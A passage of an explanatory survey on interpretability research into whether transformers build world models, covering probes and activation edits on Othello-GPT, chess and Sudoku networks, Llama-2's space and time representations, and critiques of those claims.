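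Some heads attend only to alternate moves, either those by the player about to move or those by the opponent. This suits the relative labels because a head can follow one rule, such as looking one, three and five moves back from the latest one, and always find moves by the player about to move, whichever colour that is. Hazineh and colleagues found the same two types of head in their network. Together, they made up nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 but only about a quarter in layers 7 and 8.

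The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, so it is more informative than accuracy when few squares flip. To test whether the "flipped" direction affects predictions, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the direction for its square. They then scored the predictions against a board on which that disc had its other colour. Average errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, which shows that the direction affects predictions, though the edit was less complete than changing "mine" or "theirs" directly.

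Knowing which discs were flipped would be most useful for updating the board move by move, which a transformer can't do. Nanda and colleagues therefore regarded the direction that represents flipped discs as a clue to how the network computes the board. Later work traced this computation to many local rules.

### Legal moves before the full board

If the network first computed the board state and then used it to find the legal moves, the board should be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer at which their probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final output step to every layer and looked for the first one at which every legal move ranked above every illegal one.

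From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes right before the board was, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when only 90% of the squares had to be right, and when only the squares that make each move legal were checked.

In late positions, the network may be able to predict legal moves with a simpler method than computing the full board. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so the network could combine "empty" with a feature such as "next to an opposing disc". The probes also become less accurate near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because it has a shortcut, or learned the shortcut because it has difficulty computing the board.

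Even so, the network's board representation affects its predictions late in the game. In 1,000 positions after move 30, adding a vector reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The researchers suggest that the network may contain several mechanisms for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough prediction early and later refines it using the board. Either way, an edit can show that the network uses the board but can't rule out that it also uses something else.

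### Which layers use the board

Hazineh and colleagues used another kind of edit to find out which layers' board representations affect the output. They took two games that differed only in the latest move and changed one game's activations at a single layer so that the probe would decode the other game's board. They then checked whether the output moved toward the other game's. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect at the last two layers, although probe accuracy was near its peak there.

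Brodjian and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 in a network they trained themselves. A single edit along the linear probe's directions moved predictions to +0.82 on their scale, where +1 matches the edited board. The edit worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards, even though a probe could still find the board there. They concluded that the early layers gather information from previous moves, the middle layers represent the board, and the later layers compute the legal moves from it, so editing the board there is too late.

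The board also appears in much smaller networks. Hazineh and colleagues trained versions with one to eight layers, and even one with a single layer and a single attention head produced legal moves about 95% of the time. Probe accuracy at the first layer was similar in networks of every depth. Edits to the one-layer networks had little effect, so Hazineh and colleagues concluded that these networks encode the board without using it. This evidence is weaker if the edits come after the only layer, because only the output step then remains to turn a changed board into changed moves. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one.

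More surprisingly, a network can have plenty of layers and a readable board and still be hard to edit. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same architecture on a variant that keeps flipping but lets players place a disc next to any of their own. A linear probe still recovered the board well, removing about 95% of the errors made by always guessing each square's most common state. Yet edits based on the probes reached at most +0.35, compared with +0.66 for a separate network trained to turn boards directly into activations. When they also removed flipping, none of their methods worked reliably. They suggest that simpler rules let a network predict legal moves from something simpler than the whole board.

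### What the new label changed

The 2022 measurements were correct. Linear probes still fail when squares are labelled black or white, and nonlinear probes still succeed. The 2023 work overturned the conclusion that the representation itself was nonlinear. Its simpler probes and edits strengthened the other two claims, that a probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT and that editing the board representation inside the network changes its predictions accordingly.

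The failed linear probe assumed both that the network represents the board linearly and that it classifies discs as black or white. Only the second assumption was wrong. A linear probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, and an accurate nonlinear probe can hide this mistake by converting the network's categories into the researchers' own. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of projecting our preconceptions onto a model.

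The result mattered beyond Othello because it bore on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis is true, researchers can find a feature with a linear probe and change it by adding a vector; otherwise, reverse-engineering a network becomes much harder. Othello-GPT had looked like a counterexample, so Nanda took the discovery of a linear encoding as moderate evidence for the hypothesis.

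If researchers can change the label whenever a linear probe fails, it is hard to see what could count against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues raise a related problem, which is that what counts as linear depends on which feature one considers natural. In their example, a network that predicts gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

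In Othello, labelling squares mine or theirs fixed the probes for all 64 squares with one change. It also explained why some neurons were active on alternate moves and predicted that adding a single vector would change a disc. A label chosen only to rescue the linear hypothesis would be unlikely to do all that.

Nanda was more cautious about what the result implies for language models. Othello-GPT has only one task, and knowing the board helps with it at every move. At two directions per square, the board could take up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream. A language model has many other uses for that space, so he expected one to learn such a large representation only where it improved prediction enough to justify the space.

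### Seven language models and a chess network

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether the findings extend beyond one small network. They trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters, on Othello games. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. On the championship games, error rates ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Earlier training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had seen few games.

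Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of probing for individual squares. They ran the same games through two models, took the activations from the last layer, and looked for a linear map to align the two sets. After alignment, the cosine similarity was between 0.69 and 0.97, depending on the models, the games and the method.

They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It is broader because it covers several architectures, but it is less informative about the board. Two networks that receive the same moves could have similar activations just because both store the moves. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on the random games, so whatever they had in common did not yet represent the board reliably.

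The error rate also rose when the models had to produce two moves in a row, to between 2.8% and 6.2% on random games and between 22% and 37% on championship games. If predicting the second move were no harder than predicting any single move, the error on random games should have been about 0.2%. Yuan and Søgaard see this as a sign that testing one move at a time overstates what the models have learned.

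Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online chess games, after which 99.9% of its suggested moves were legal. Their linear probes identified the piece on each square and were most accurate around layers 7 and 8. The probes worked with the absolute labels white and black, so the mine-versus-theirs encoding is not a general rule for board games. Absolute labels may work in chess because the pieces never change colour.

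To remove from the board the piece that the network was about to move, Davis and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square. The probability that the network gave to moves that were legal without the piece averaged 41% before the edit and 89% after it. A random vector of the same length left the network's top move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the activations.

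They also tried directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to break activations down into many features without labels. Edits with these directions hardly improved on the unedited 41%. Davis and colleagues think the autoencoders split the activations in ways that don't correspond to pieces and squares. A linear probe avoids this problem because the researcher supplies the labels, but the researcher has to choose the right ones.

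The edits need tuning. *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, an earlier abstract on a chess network, found that for the output to stay valid, the added vector has to shrink exponentially as the game gets longer.

Davis and colleagues also compared games that reached the same position by different routes. The network's activations for these games were more similar than its activations for unrelated positions at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Some similarity is expected because such games usually share many moves. The widening gap is better evidence that the network gradually replaces the move history with the board position.

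### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for Othello has 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Nothing in the probe connects "mine on C4" with "mine on C5" or with "theirs on C4". *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether such a "bag of features" can fully describe how a network represents information, since most computer programs use data with far more structure.

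Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that makes these connections explicit. It learns one vector *q* for each square and one vector *f* for each of the three states. It also learns a linear map from the activations *h* to a matrix *B*(*h*), which records which state goes with which square. The score for state *c* on square *i* is

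*q*ᵢᵀ *B*(*h*) *f*_c

This probe uses the same vector for "mine" on all 64 squares. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each state, it reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% of the parameters of an ordinary linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and states, its accuracy fell to 85%. The probe can therefore be smaller because of its structure, and not simply because the ordinary probe has redundant parameters.

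For any fixed square and state, the new probe's score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so each pair of square and state has a single direction. These directions closely matched the ones that ordinary linear probes had learned independently. The new probe therefore refines the 2023 result without contradicting it.

The learned square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. This structure could have come from correlations in the board positions, which was a weakness of the three-dimensional pictures in the 2022 paper. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones that encoded the same boards as sums of random vectors. Board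 distance then explained only 24% of the variance, so some of the structure comes from the network.

Edits with the new probe brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried many edit strengths for each test case, so this shows only that a suitable strength exists, and one strength may not work for every case. Their probe also shows that the directions can be factored into separate square and state vectors, but they leave open whether Othello-GPT's own computation uses those factors.

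### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

The choice of label caused a similar problem in Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely. They then probed its activations just after it received the starting digits.

Linear probes trained, as in the Othello work, to identify the digit in each cell never did better than about 80%. Kniazev and Fijalkow then probed for which digits could still go in each cell, and those probes were perfect in layers 4 to 6. Probes in the middle layers for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or 3×3 box were also perfect.

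The last two results are connected. For a given digit and cell, let *u*, *v* and *w* be 1 if the digit is in the cell's row, column or box, respectively, and 0 if not. If the cell is empty, the digit can go there only if *u* + *v* + *w* = 0, which a linear probe can check with a cut-off at one half. The same three numbers don't determine what the cell contains. If all three are 1 for the digit 5, the cell may contain a 5, or it may be empty, with 5s elsewhere in its row, column and box.

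The directions for possible digits fit this account. For the same digit, the directions of two cells that share only a row, column or box have a cosine similarity of about 0.33. For cells that share two of these, such as a row and a box, the similarity is about 0.65. If each cell's direction were the sum of three equally long, perpendicular vectors, one each for its row, column and box, the similarities would be 1/3 and 2/3.

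To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited its activations in 300 positions so that they represented the digit it was about to place as already present in the relevant row, column and box. When they made the edit at layer 4, the digit's score fell by about 25 from an average of 16.8, and the network chose a different move in more than 99% of cases. Any large disturbance might have changed the move, but the new move was still valid on the original board 73% of the time, which suggests that the edit left much of the network's other information intact. They tested only one architecture and one editing method, so it is unknown how far the pattern extends to other puzzles.

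## October 2023: Maps and timelines in Llama-2, and the first objections

Li and colleagues had left open whether a model trained on ordinary text represents anything comparable to Othello-GPT's board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. With linear probes, they could predict where places are, when people died and when songs came out. They saw this as evidence that language models learn world models. Critics replied within days that a correlation with location is not a map, and that nobody had shown that the models use the information the probes found.

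### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names, each paired with a location or a date. For the world dataset they took towns, natural features and buildings from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model may never have learned where an obscure place is. The New York City names came from the city government's list of schools, churches, bridges and other points of interest. For historical figures they chose roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. They added the creator's name to the titles of songs, films and books, as in "Stephen King's It", because many titles are too generic to identify a work.

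The researchers put all of a creator's works on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that a probe could not date a song by identifying its singer. Other clues remained. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province. The researchers rewrote names such as "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the state, but "Iowa" still appears a few tokens earlier. Some headlines also strongly suggest their date, such as one about socially distanced pilgrims arriving in Mecca. Researchers later measured how much the spelling of the names alone reveals.

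### Coordinates and dates from one token

The researchers ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, where the attention steps have had a chance to combine all the tokens of the name. This gives 4,096 numbers per layer in the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and 8,192 in the largest, with 70 billion. The probes used ridge regression, which finds the weights *W* that minimise

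‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Here *A* holds the activations, with one row per name, and *Y* holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to fit chance patterns in the training data.

The table gives R² on held-out names, using activations from 60% of the way through the layers.

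| Dataset | Names | Probe predicts | R², 7B | R², 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
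| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. Nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units improved R² over linear probes by at most 0.02 and sometimes did worse, so there was no sign of the gap between the two that had suggested the labels were wrong in Othello.

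The map is less precise than an R² of 0.91 may suggest. The typical error is about √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true values, which is 30% of the standard deviation here. If the longitudes had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, a typical error would be 21 degrees, or about 1,800 kilometres at the latitude of New York. For the New York City dataset, the same formula gives a typical error of 80% of the standard deviation, so even the largest model's probe is only a little better than always guessing the average location.

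Gurnee and Tegmark also varied the text before the name. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude first made almost no difference, which suggests that it retrieves the information whether or not it is prompted to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² more than they expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered it, probably because this breaks the name into unfamiliar tokens. For headlines, probing at an added full stop worked better than probing at the last word.

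### Country labels or a map?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out that a probe could score well even if the model contained no map. Suppose Llama-2 has a separate feature for each country, such as "is in France", "is in Japan" and "is in Brazil", but nothing that relates the countries to one another. A latitude probe could multiply these features by 46, 36 and −10, the approximate latitudes of the countries' centers, and add the results. For Paris, only the "is in France" feature is active, so the probe would output 46, less than three degrees off. The probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels, because the model would represent only which country each place is in.

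To test for this, they removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate places in that country. A probe that relies on country labels has no useful weight for a country it was not trained on. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

They scored these tests by proximity error. For each place, this is the share of all the probe's predictions that land closer to the true location than the prediction for that place does. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. The measure allows for how densely places are packed, since missing by 500 kilometres is a bigger mistake on the US East Coast than in Siberia. The results for the 70B model were:

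| Dataset | Group | Error with group in training data | Error with group held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Holding out a country more than doubles the error, to 0.164, but that is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model represents relative positions and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They called this weak evidence because the model could have features for regions other than countries. A feature for "is in Scandinavia", for example, would help a probe place Norway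 even if it was trained without any Norwegian towns. In New York, the error for a held-out borough is 0.433, so there is little sign of a map at that scale.

The time probes lose little accuracy when a century is left out of their training data, but their test is easier. The missing century usually has neighbours on both sides, and names and subjects change gradually, so a probe can place people from that century between those from the centuries it was trained on. Predicting dates later than any in the training data is harder.

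Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, tried this with a different method. They used commercial models that turn a whole text into a single vector. To define a time axis, they subtracted the vectors of late texts from those of early ones and added up the differences. They then ordered other texts by how closely their vectors matched this axis. On newspaper articles from 2020 to 2025, the method worked well for days that fell between the examples used to define the axis, but failed for earlier and later days. They concluded that the axis reflects changes in what the news was about rather than a general direction for time.

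A latitude probe might also be adding together separate directions for the latitudes of cities and lakes. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole types of entity out of the probe's training data. On the world dataset, the error for the 70B model rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so most of what the probe learned from other types of place carried over to the held-out type. Songs, films and books were the main exception, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The probe still put works of an unseen type in roughly the right order, and the researchers suspect it misjudged their dates because the types are unevenly spread over time.

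### Fewer directions and single neurons

Even a linear probe can memorise a good deal if it has thousands of weights. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained smaller probes on the activations' principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which can be found without coordinates or dates. The probes needed more than a few components because the first several grouped the names by type of entity. As the researchers added components, the order of the predictions improved much faster than R², which also depends on their exact values. They saw this as further evidence that the model represents relative positions and that the probe needs extra weights to convert these into exact values.

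Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found that far fewer directions can be enough. They used partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the answer. In the 13B model, seven directions predicted birth years with an R² of 0.91. The target was the year the model gave when asked, whether or not it was correct, so the result links the activations to the model's answers.

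Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, meaning that the neurons read from or write to that direction. When they projected the activations onto these weights, the results tracked location or date across all the types of entity in a dataset. The neurons were not trained on coordinates, but the researchers had chosen them for their similarity to probes that were. They called the neurons very strong evidence that the model learns and uses these features. However, a neuron that reads a direction may have little effect on the output, so this conclusion needed support from an intervention.

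A 2024 revision of the paper added interventions. The researchers fixed the activation of one time neuron in layer 19 of the 7B model at a series of values while the model predicted the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. Changing the activation could change the model's prediction for all three works. The neuron can therefore influence which decade the model names, but three prompts are too few to show how generally the model relies on it.

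They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for the Wikipedia passages where this worsened the 7B model's predictions most. For one space neuron, many of the most affected predictions were of the word "Europe". In a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. The other space neuron mattered most for tropical climate classifications, and one of the time neurons for the titles of singles and albums from the early 1990s. These contexts fit the neurons' supposed roles, but they are the ten worst cases for each neuron, so they don't show how much the neurons matter on average.

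### How far the conclusion went

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote in the original abstract that their analysis supports the view that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". They went further in the discussion, writing that, given a large enough model and enough data, "next token prediction alone is sufficient for learning a literal map of the world".

Elsewhere in the paper, they cautioned that decoding a location does not show that the model uses it, and wrote that they had "barely scratched the surface" of how models learn, recall and use these representations. In preliminary experiments, the models had trouble answering basic questions about spatial and temporal relations without reasoning in several steps. This made it hard to test whether changing a place's represented position would change an answer. The revised abstract replaced "literal world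 models" with the claim that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also doubted that the models store literal latitudes and longitudes. They conjectured that a model has reference points at several scales, such as countries and cities, and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones. If so, the country-membership features at issue could be part of the map, provided the model arranges them in relation to one another.

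### The reply from Marcus and Ernest Davis

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in his newsletter while the paper was still spreading on X. He had little doubt about the measurements but rejected Gurnee and Tegmark's interpretation of them. He wrote that texts about Texas mention Dallas and Austin together, and texts about the Great Lakes mention Chicago and Milwaukee together. A system that learns such patterns will have internal states that correlate with location, but in his view this does not give it a map that can support reliable inferences about new questions.

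He also pointed out that the paper's world map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, thousands of miles from the US East Coast. No competent person would make that mistake, but the error may come from the probe rather than from Llama-2, because the map shows the probe's predictions.

Some misplacement of this kind follows from the method. Least squares pulls predictions towards the average, so a difference of one degree in true longitude produces a difference of only about R² degrees in the prediction. If the average longitude in the data were 0° and R² were 0.91, a probe would on average put places at New York's longitude, 74° west, at about 67° west, which is in the ocean. Individual predictions then scatter east and west of that longitude, typically by many degrees. Defending the map this way also weakens Gurnee and Tegmark's case, because if the map's errors may come from the probe,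 some of its accuracy may too, which was the country-membership worry.

Marcus had asked the computer scientist Ernest Davis about the paper, and Davis suggested testing whether the model uses these positions by asking it how far a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model works out distances from the decoded positions, it should give the distance from the misplaced point. Davis was willing to bet "very long odds" that it would not. He thought that result would be evidence that the model does not use the map, and that anyone who disagreed would have to explain why.

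The test is good because it predicts a specific wrong answer, much as an edit to Othello-GPT predicts specific illegal moves. But a correct distance would be inconclusive, because the model might have memorised it from text or might represent the city's position more accurately than the probe can read. Editing the position and then asking for a distance would avoid some of this ambiguity.

In a footnote, Marcus passed on another point from Ernest Davis, that the extracted model represents longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, with no sign that the two ends meet. This too comes from how Gurnee and Tegmark set up the probe. They trained it to predict longitude as an ordinary number, so predicting 179° west for a place at 179° east counts as an error of 358 degrees instead of 2. The probe therefore could not have revealed a circle even if Llama-2 represented longitude as one.

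### Maps from text before Llama-2

Lastly, Marcus complained that the finding was not new. Researchers had been recovering geography from text for at least fourteen years, and their methods are relevant to what the Llama-2 result can show.

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped US cities from text without a neural network. They reasoned that newspapers tend to write about nearby cities in similar contexts. They took samples of three to five million words each from three US newspapers, counted how often every word occurred in every paragraph, and compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word, a technique called latent semantic analysis. They then arranged 50 large US cities on a plane so that cities with similar vectors lay close together.

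The method used no coordinates, yet one axis of the plane correlated with longitude and the other with latitude. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.32 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.29 and 0.40 for the *New York Times*, and 0.32 and 0.44 for the *Los Angeles Times*. These results are much weaker than those from Llama-2, but a probe has the advantage of training on thousands of true locations.

A map made only from similarities also has no orientation. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) explains that the word statistics in the 2009 study could not distinguish latitude from longitude, or a correct map from one with north and south reversed. With a probe, the training labels supply the orientation.

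Later studies did use true values. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) predicted numerical attributes of countries and other geopolitical entities from static word embeddings. According to Heinzerling and Inui, Gupta and colleagues ranked the entities well but did not evaluate the absolute values. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) fitted word embeddings to the real positions of cities with a linear transformation and measured the error for each city. This is essentially a linear probe for location, but they used it to compare embeddings, not to argue about world models.

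The closest precedent is *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), in which Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people. The average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, accurate enough to find the continent but not much more. They called the models' geographic information limited, but suggested that more might be available from complex patterns of co-occurrence, because larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones.

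Liétard and colleagues also compared the language models with Word2Vec, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. They scored each probe by how far its error fell below the error on randomly shuffled coordinates. For cities, nonlinear probes reduced the error by 67% on Word2Vec and 59% on the larger BERT, the best of the language models. Linear probes reduced it by 50% on Word2Vec and 56% on BERT. They concluded that the context-sensitive models did not do significantly better overall than Word2Vec.

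Gurnee and Tegmark cited the studies from 2017 and 2021 as the closest to their own. They said that they had used models about 100 times larger and ten times as many labelled places, and had confirmed the suggestion that larger models encode more geographic information. These differences explain why their map was better, but they don't address the Word2Vec result, which raises the possibility that a probe could recover much of the same map from word statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own datasets, a comparison that *World Properties without World Models* (2026) later made.

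### Do the models use the positions?

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) published the first answer, *More than Correlation*, two months later. They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities from the activations of two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They then used the probes' gradients to change the activations, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT.

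In their main test, GPT-Neo had to complete prompts that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". They changed the activations at the last token of the city's name after layer 12. Moving the decoded location closer to the true one raised the share of correct answers by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered the share by about 50 points, to almost zero.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a more accurate location could not help much because the model was already close to its best performance. But if a fall of 50 points brought accuracy close to zero, the model had been naming the right country only about half the time. It had plenty of room to improve, and correcting the decoded position did not fix its mistakes. The collapse in accuracy is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because activations can be moved any distance from the right location,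 and a large enough disturbance would damage almost any prediction. Random noise had no effect in a related experiment, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for this one.

The related experiment was more like an Othello edit, because it aimed at a particular new location. The researchers changed GPT-Neo's activations for Tokyo until the probe decoded the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from the final layer, then gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea. The scores moved as predicted, but too little to change the classifier's answer. That answer also came from a classifier the researchers had trained, rather than from the model's own next-word prediction.

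Even a successful edit would not rule out that the model relies only on word statistics. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from the fact that these statistics mirror geography. A model that relies only on them could arrange cities internally according to how people write about them, and that arrangement would also match the real map to some degree. Changing it would still affect the output.

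The essay proposes testing cases where real-world facts and word statistics disagree. Sydney, for example, probably appears with "Australia" more often than Canberra does, though Canberra is the capital. A researcher could adjust the model's activations to match either the facts or the statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves the predictions more. Chen and colleagues tested only the match with real locations. The essay adds that a model trained only to predict text should be scored by how well it predicts text, since a common mistake can be the most likely next word.

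Heinzerling and Inui tested a wider range of facts in Llama-2. They added multiples of a property's direction to the activations around a name and recorded the model's answers. When they asked the 13B model for Karl Popper's birth year, its answer moved from the correct 1902 to 1929, 1957 and 1968 as they made larger edits along one direction. They used rank correlation to measure how consistently the answer rose with the size of the edit, where 1 means that it never fell. The average was 0.84 for birth years, over 100 new people, and 0.55 for longitude.

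The edits also had large side effects. Pushing along the direction for birth year changed the stated year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. That is partly reasonable, since people born later usually die later, but side effects were common across all the properties. Their average correlation was 0.58 in the 13B model, compared with 0.85 for the intended effects. In the 7B model the averages were closer, at 0.53 and 0.65. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some directions may encode something like "a larger number", which the model then turns into a year, a height or a population depending on the question.

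These results are better evidence that the model uses these representations than Gurnee and Tegmark had, especially for dates. They do not show that the model compares entities by their positions. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a model asked who was born earlier, Einstein or Popper, compares their positions along the birth-year direction. Ernest Davis raised the same kind of question about distances between cities.

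*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence of this kind for small scenes, using relations between objects such as "left of" and "in front of". Adding a direction such as "right" to the activations made the model name the new direction in 74.3% of cases. However, the researchers added it at the last token, just before the model answered, so the edit may have made the word "right" more likely without changing any internal representation of where the objects are. The experiments also involve no knowledge of real geography.

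### Is longitude a line or a circle?

Chen and colleagues dealt with part of the longitude objection by changing how they trained the probe. Instead of the squared error in degrees, they minimised the distance over the surface of the Earth between the predicted and true locations. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, a difference in latitude Δφ, a difference in longitude Δλ, and a sphere of radius *r*, this distance is

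2*r* arcsin √(sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2))

Adding 360 degrees to Δλ leaves the result unchanged, so 179° east and 179° west count as close together. The formula also accounts for degrees of longitude being shorter near the poles.

On GPT-Neo, this change produced a recognisably better map. With squared error, each country's cities formed a shapeless blob, and China's overlapped with Japan's, whereas with distance the countries separated and roughly filled their real territories. So at least some of the distortion Marcus objected to can come from how researchers train the probe. Chen and colleagues also took the better map as a sign that the model has learned the shape of the Earth, but that doesn't follow, because the distance formula used to train the probe already assumes a spherical Earth.

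Feuerstein and colleagues tested the circle more directly, using a text-embedding model from Google. They divided well-known places from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset into three stretches going east: Manhattan to Budapest, Budapest to Tokyo, and Tokyo across the Pacific back to Manhattan. They then checked whether their method could put the places in each stretch in order, scoring the result by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

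| Stretch | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 89% |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 73% |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 92% |

The Pacific stretch matters most because a straight line of longitudes would give the wrong order there. Going east from Tokyo, longitude rises from 140 to 180, jumps to −180 and rises again to −74. If the embeddings held only longitude, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would point towards lower values. It would correctly put the American places after the Asian ones but reverse the order within each group. With half the places in each group, about as many pairs would be wrong as right, and τ would be close to 0. The τ of 0.848 therefore counts against a single straight line in this model.

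This result does not yet show a complete circle. The three stretches need different axes, since no single axis can keep rising around the globe and return to its starting point, and the test does not check whether the stretches join into one ring. The method also ranks places by how much they resemble those at one end of a stretch compared with those at the other, so Los Angeles might come before Chicago on the way from Tokyo because texts connect it more with Asia. The names also included the country, which helps to separate the Asian places from the American ones. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model "may be capturing a circular representation of longitude", and they are working on a version that projects places onto a circle instead of a line.

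## 2024 to 2026: The board is computed by many local rules

By the end of 2023 researchers could read and edit Othello-GPT's board, but they did not know how the network computed it from the moves. It might have learned a compact algorithm that fits into eight layers, or many rules of thumb that together usually give the right answer. In July 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, working in a research training programme under Nanda, published an interim report with evidence for the rules of thumb. Their best guess was that the network's algorithm is a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each concern a small part of the board.

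### One neuron and its rule

Each layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons in its feed-forward network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and, when that sum is high enough, adds a fixed vector to the stream. Comparing this vector with the directions of a linear probe shows which squares the neuron changes.

The group's case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, began with one square, C4, after the sixth move of a game. After layer 0, the first layer, the probe gave C4 about even odds of being "mine" or "theirs". After layer 1, it correctly read "theirs". Neuron 421 in layer 1 made one of the largest contributions to this change. The case study concluded that the neuron follows a rule: if A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

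Squares A4 to D4 form a line from the edge to the centre. If a move to A4 traps discs on B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, then B4, C4 and D4 all hold discs of the player who just moved. That player is now the opponent, because the turn has passed, so the correct label for those three squares is "theirs".

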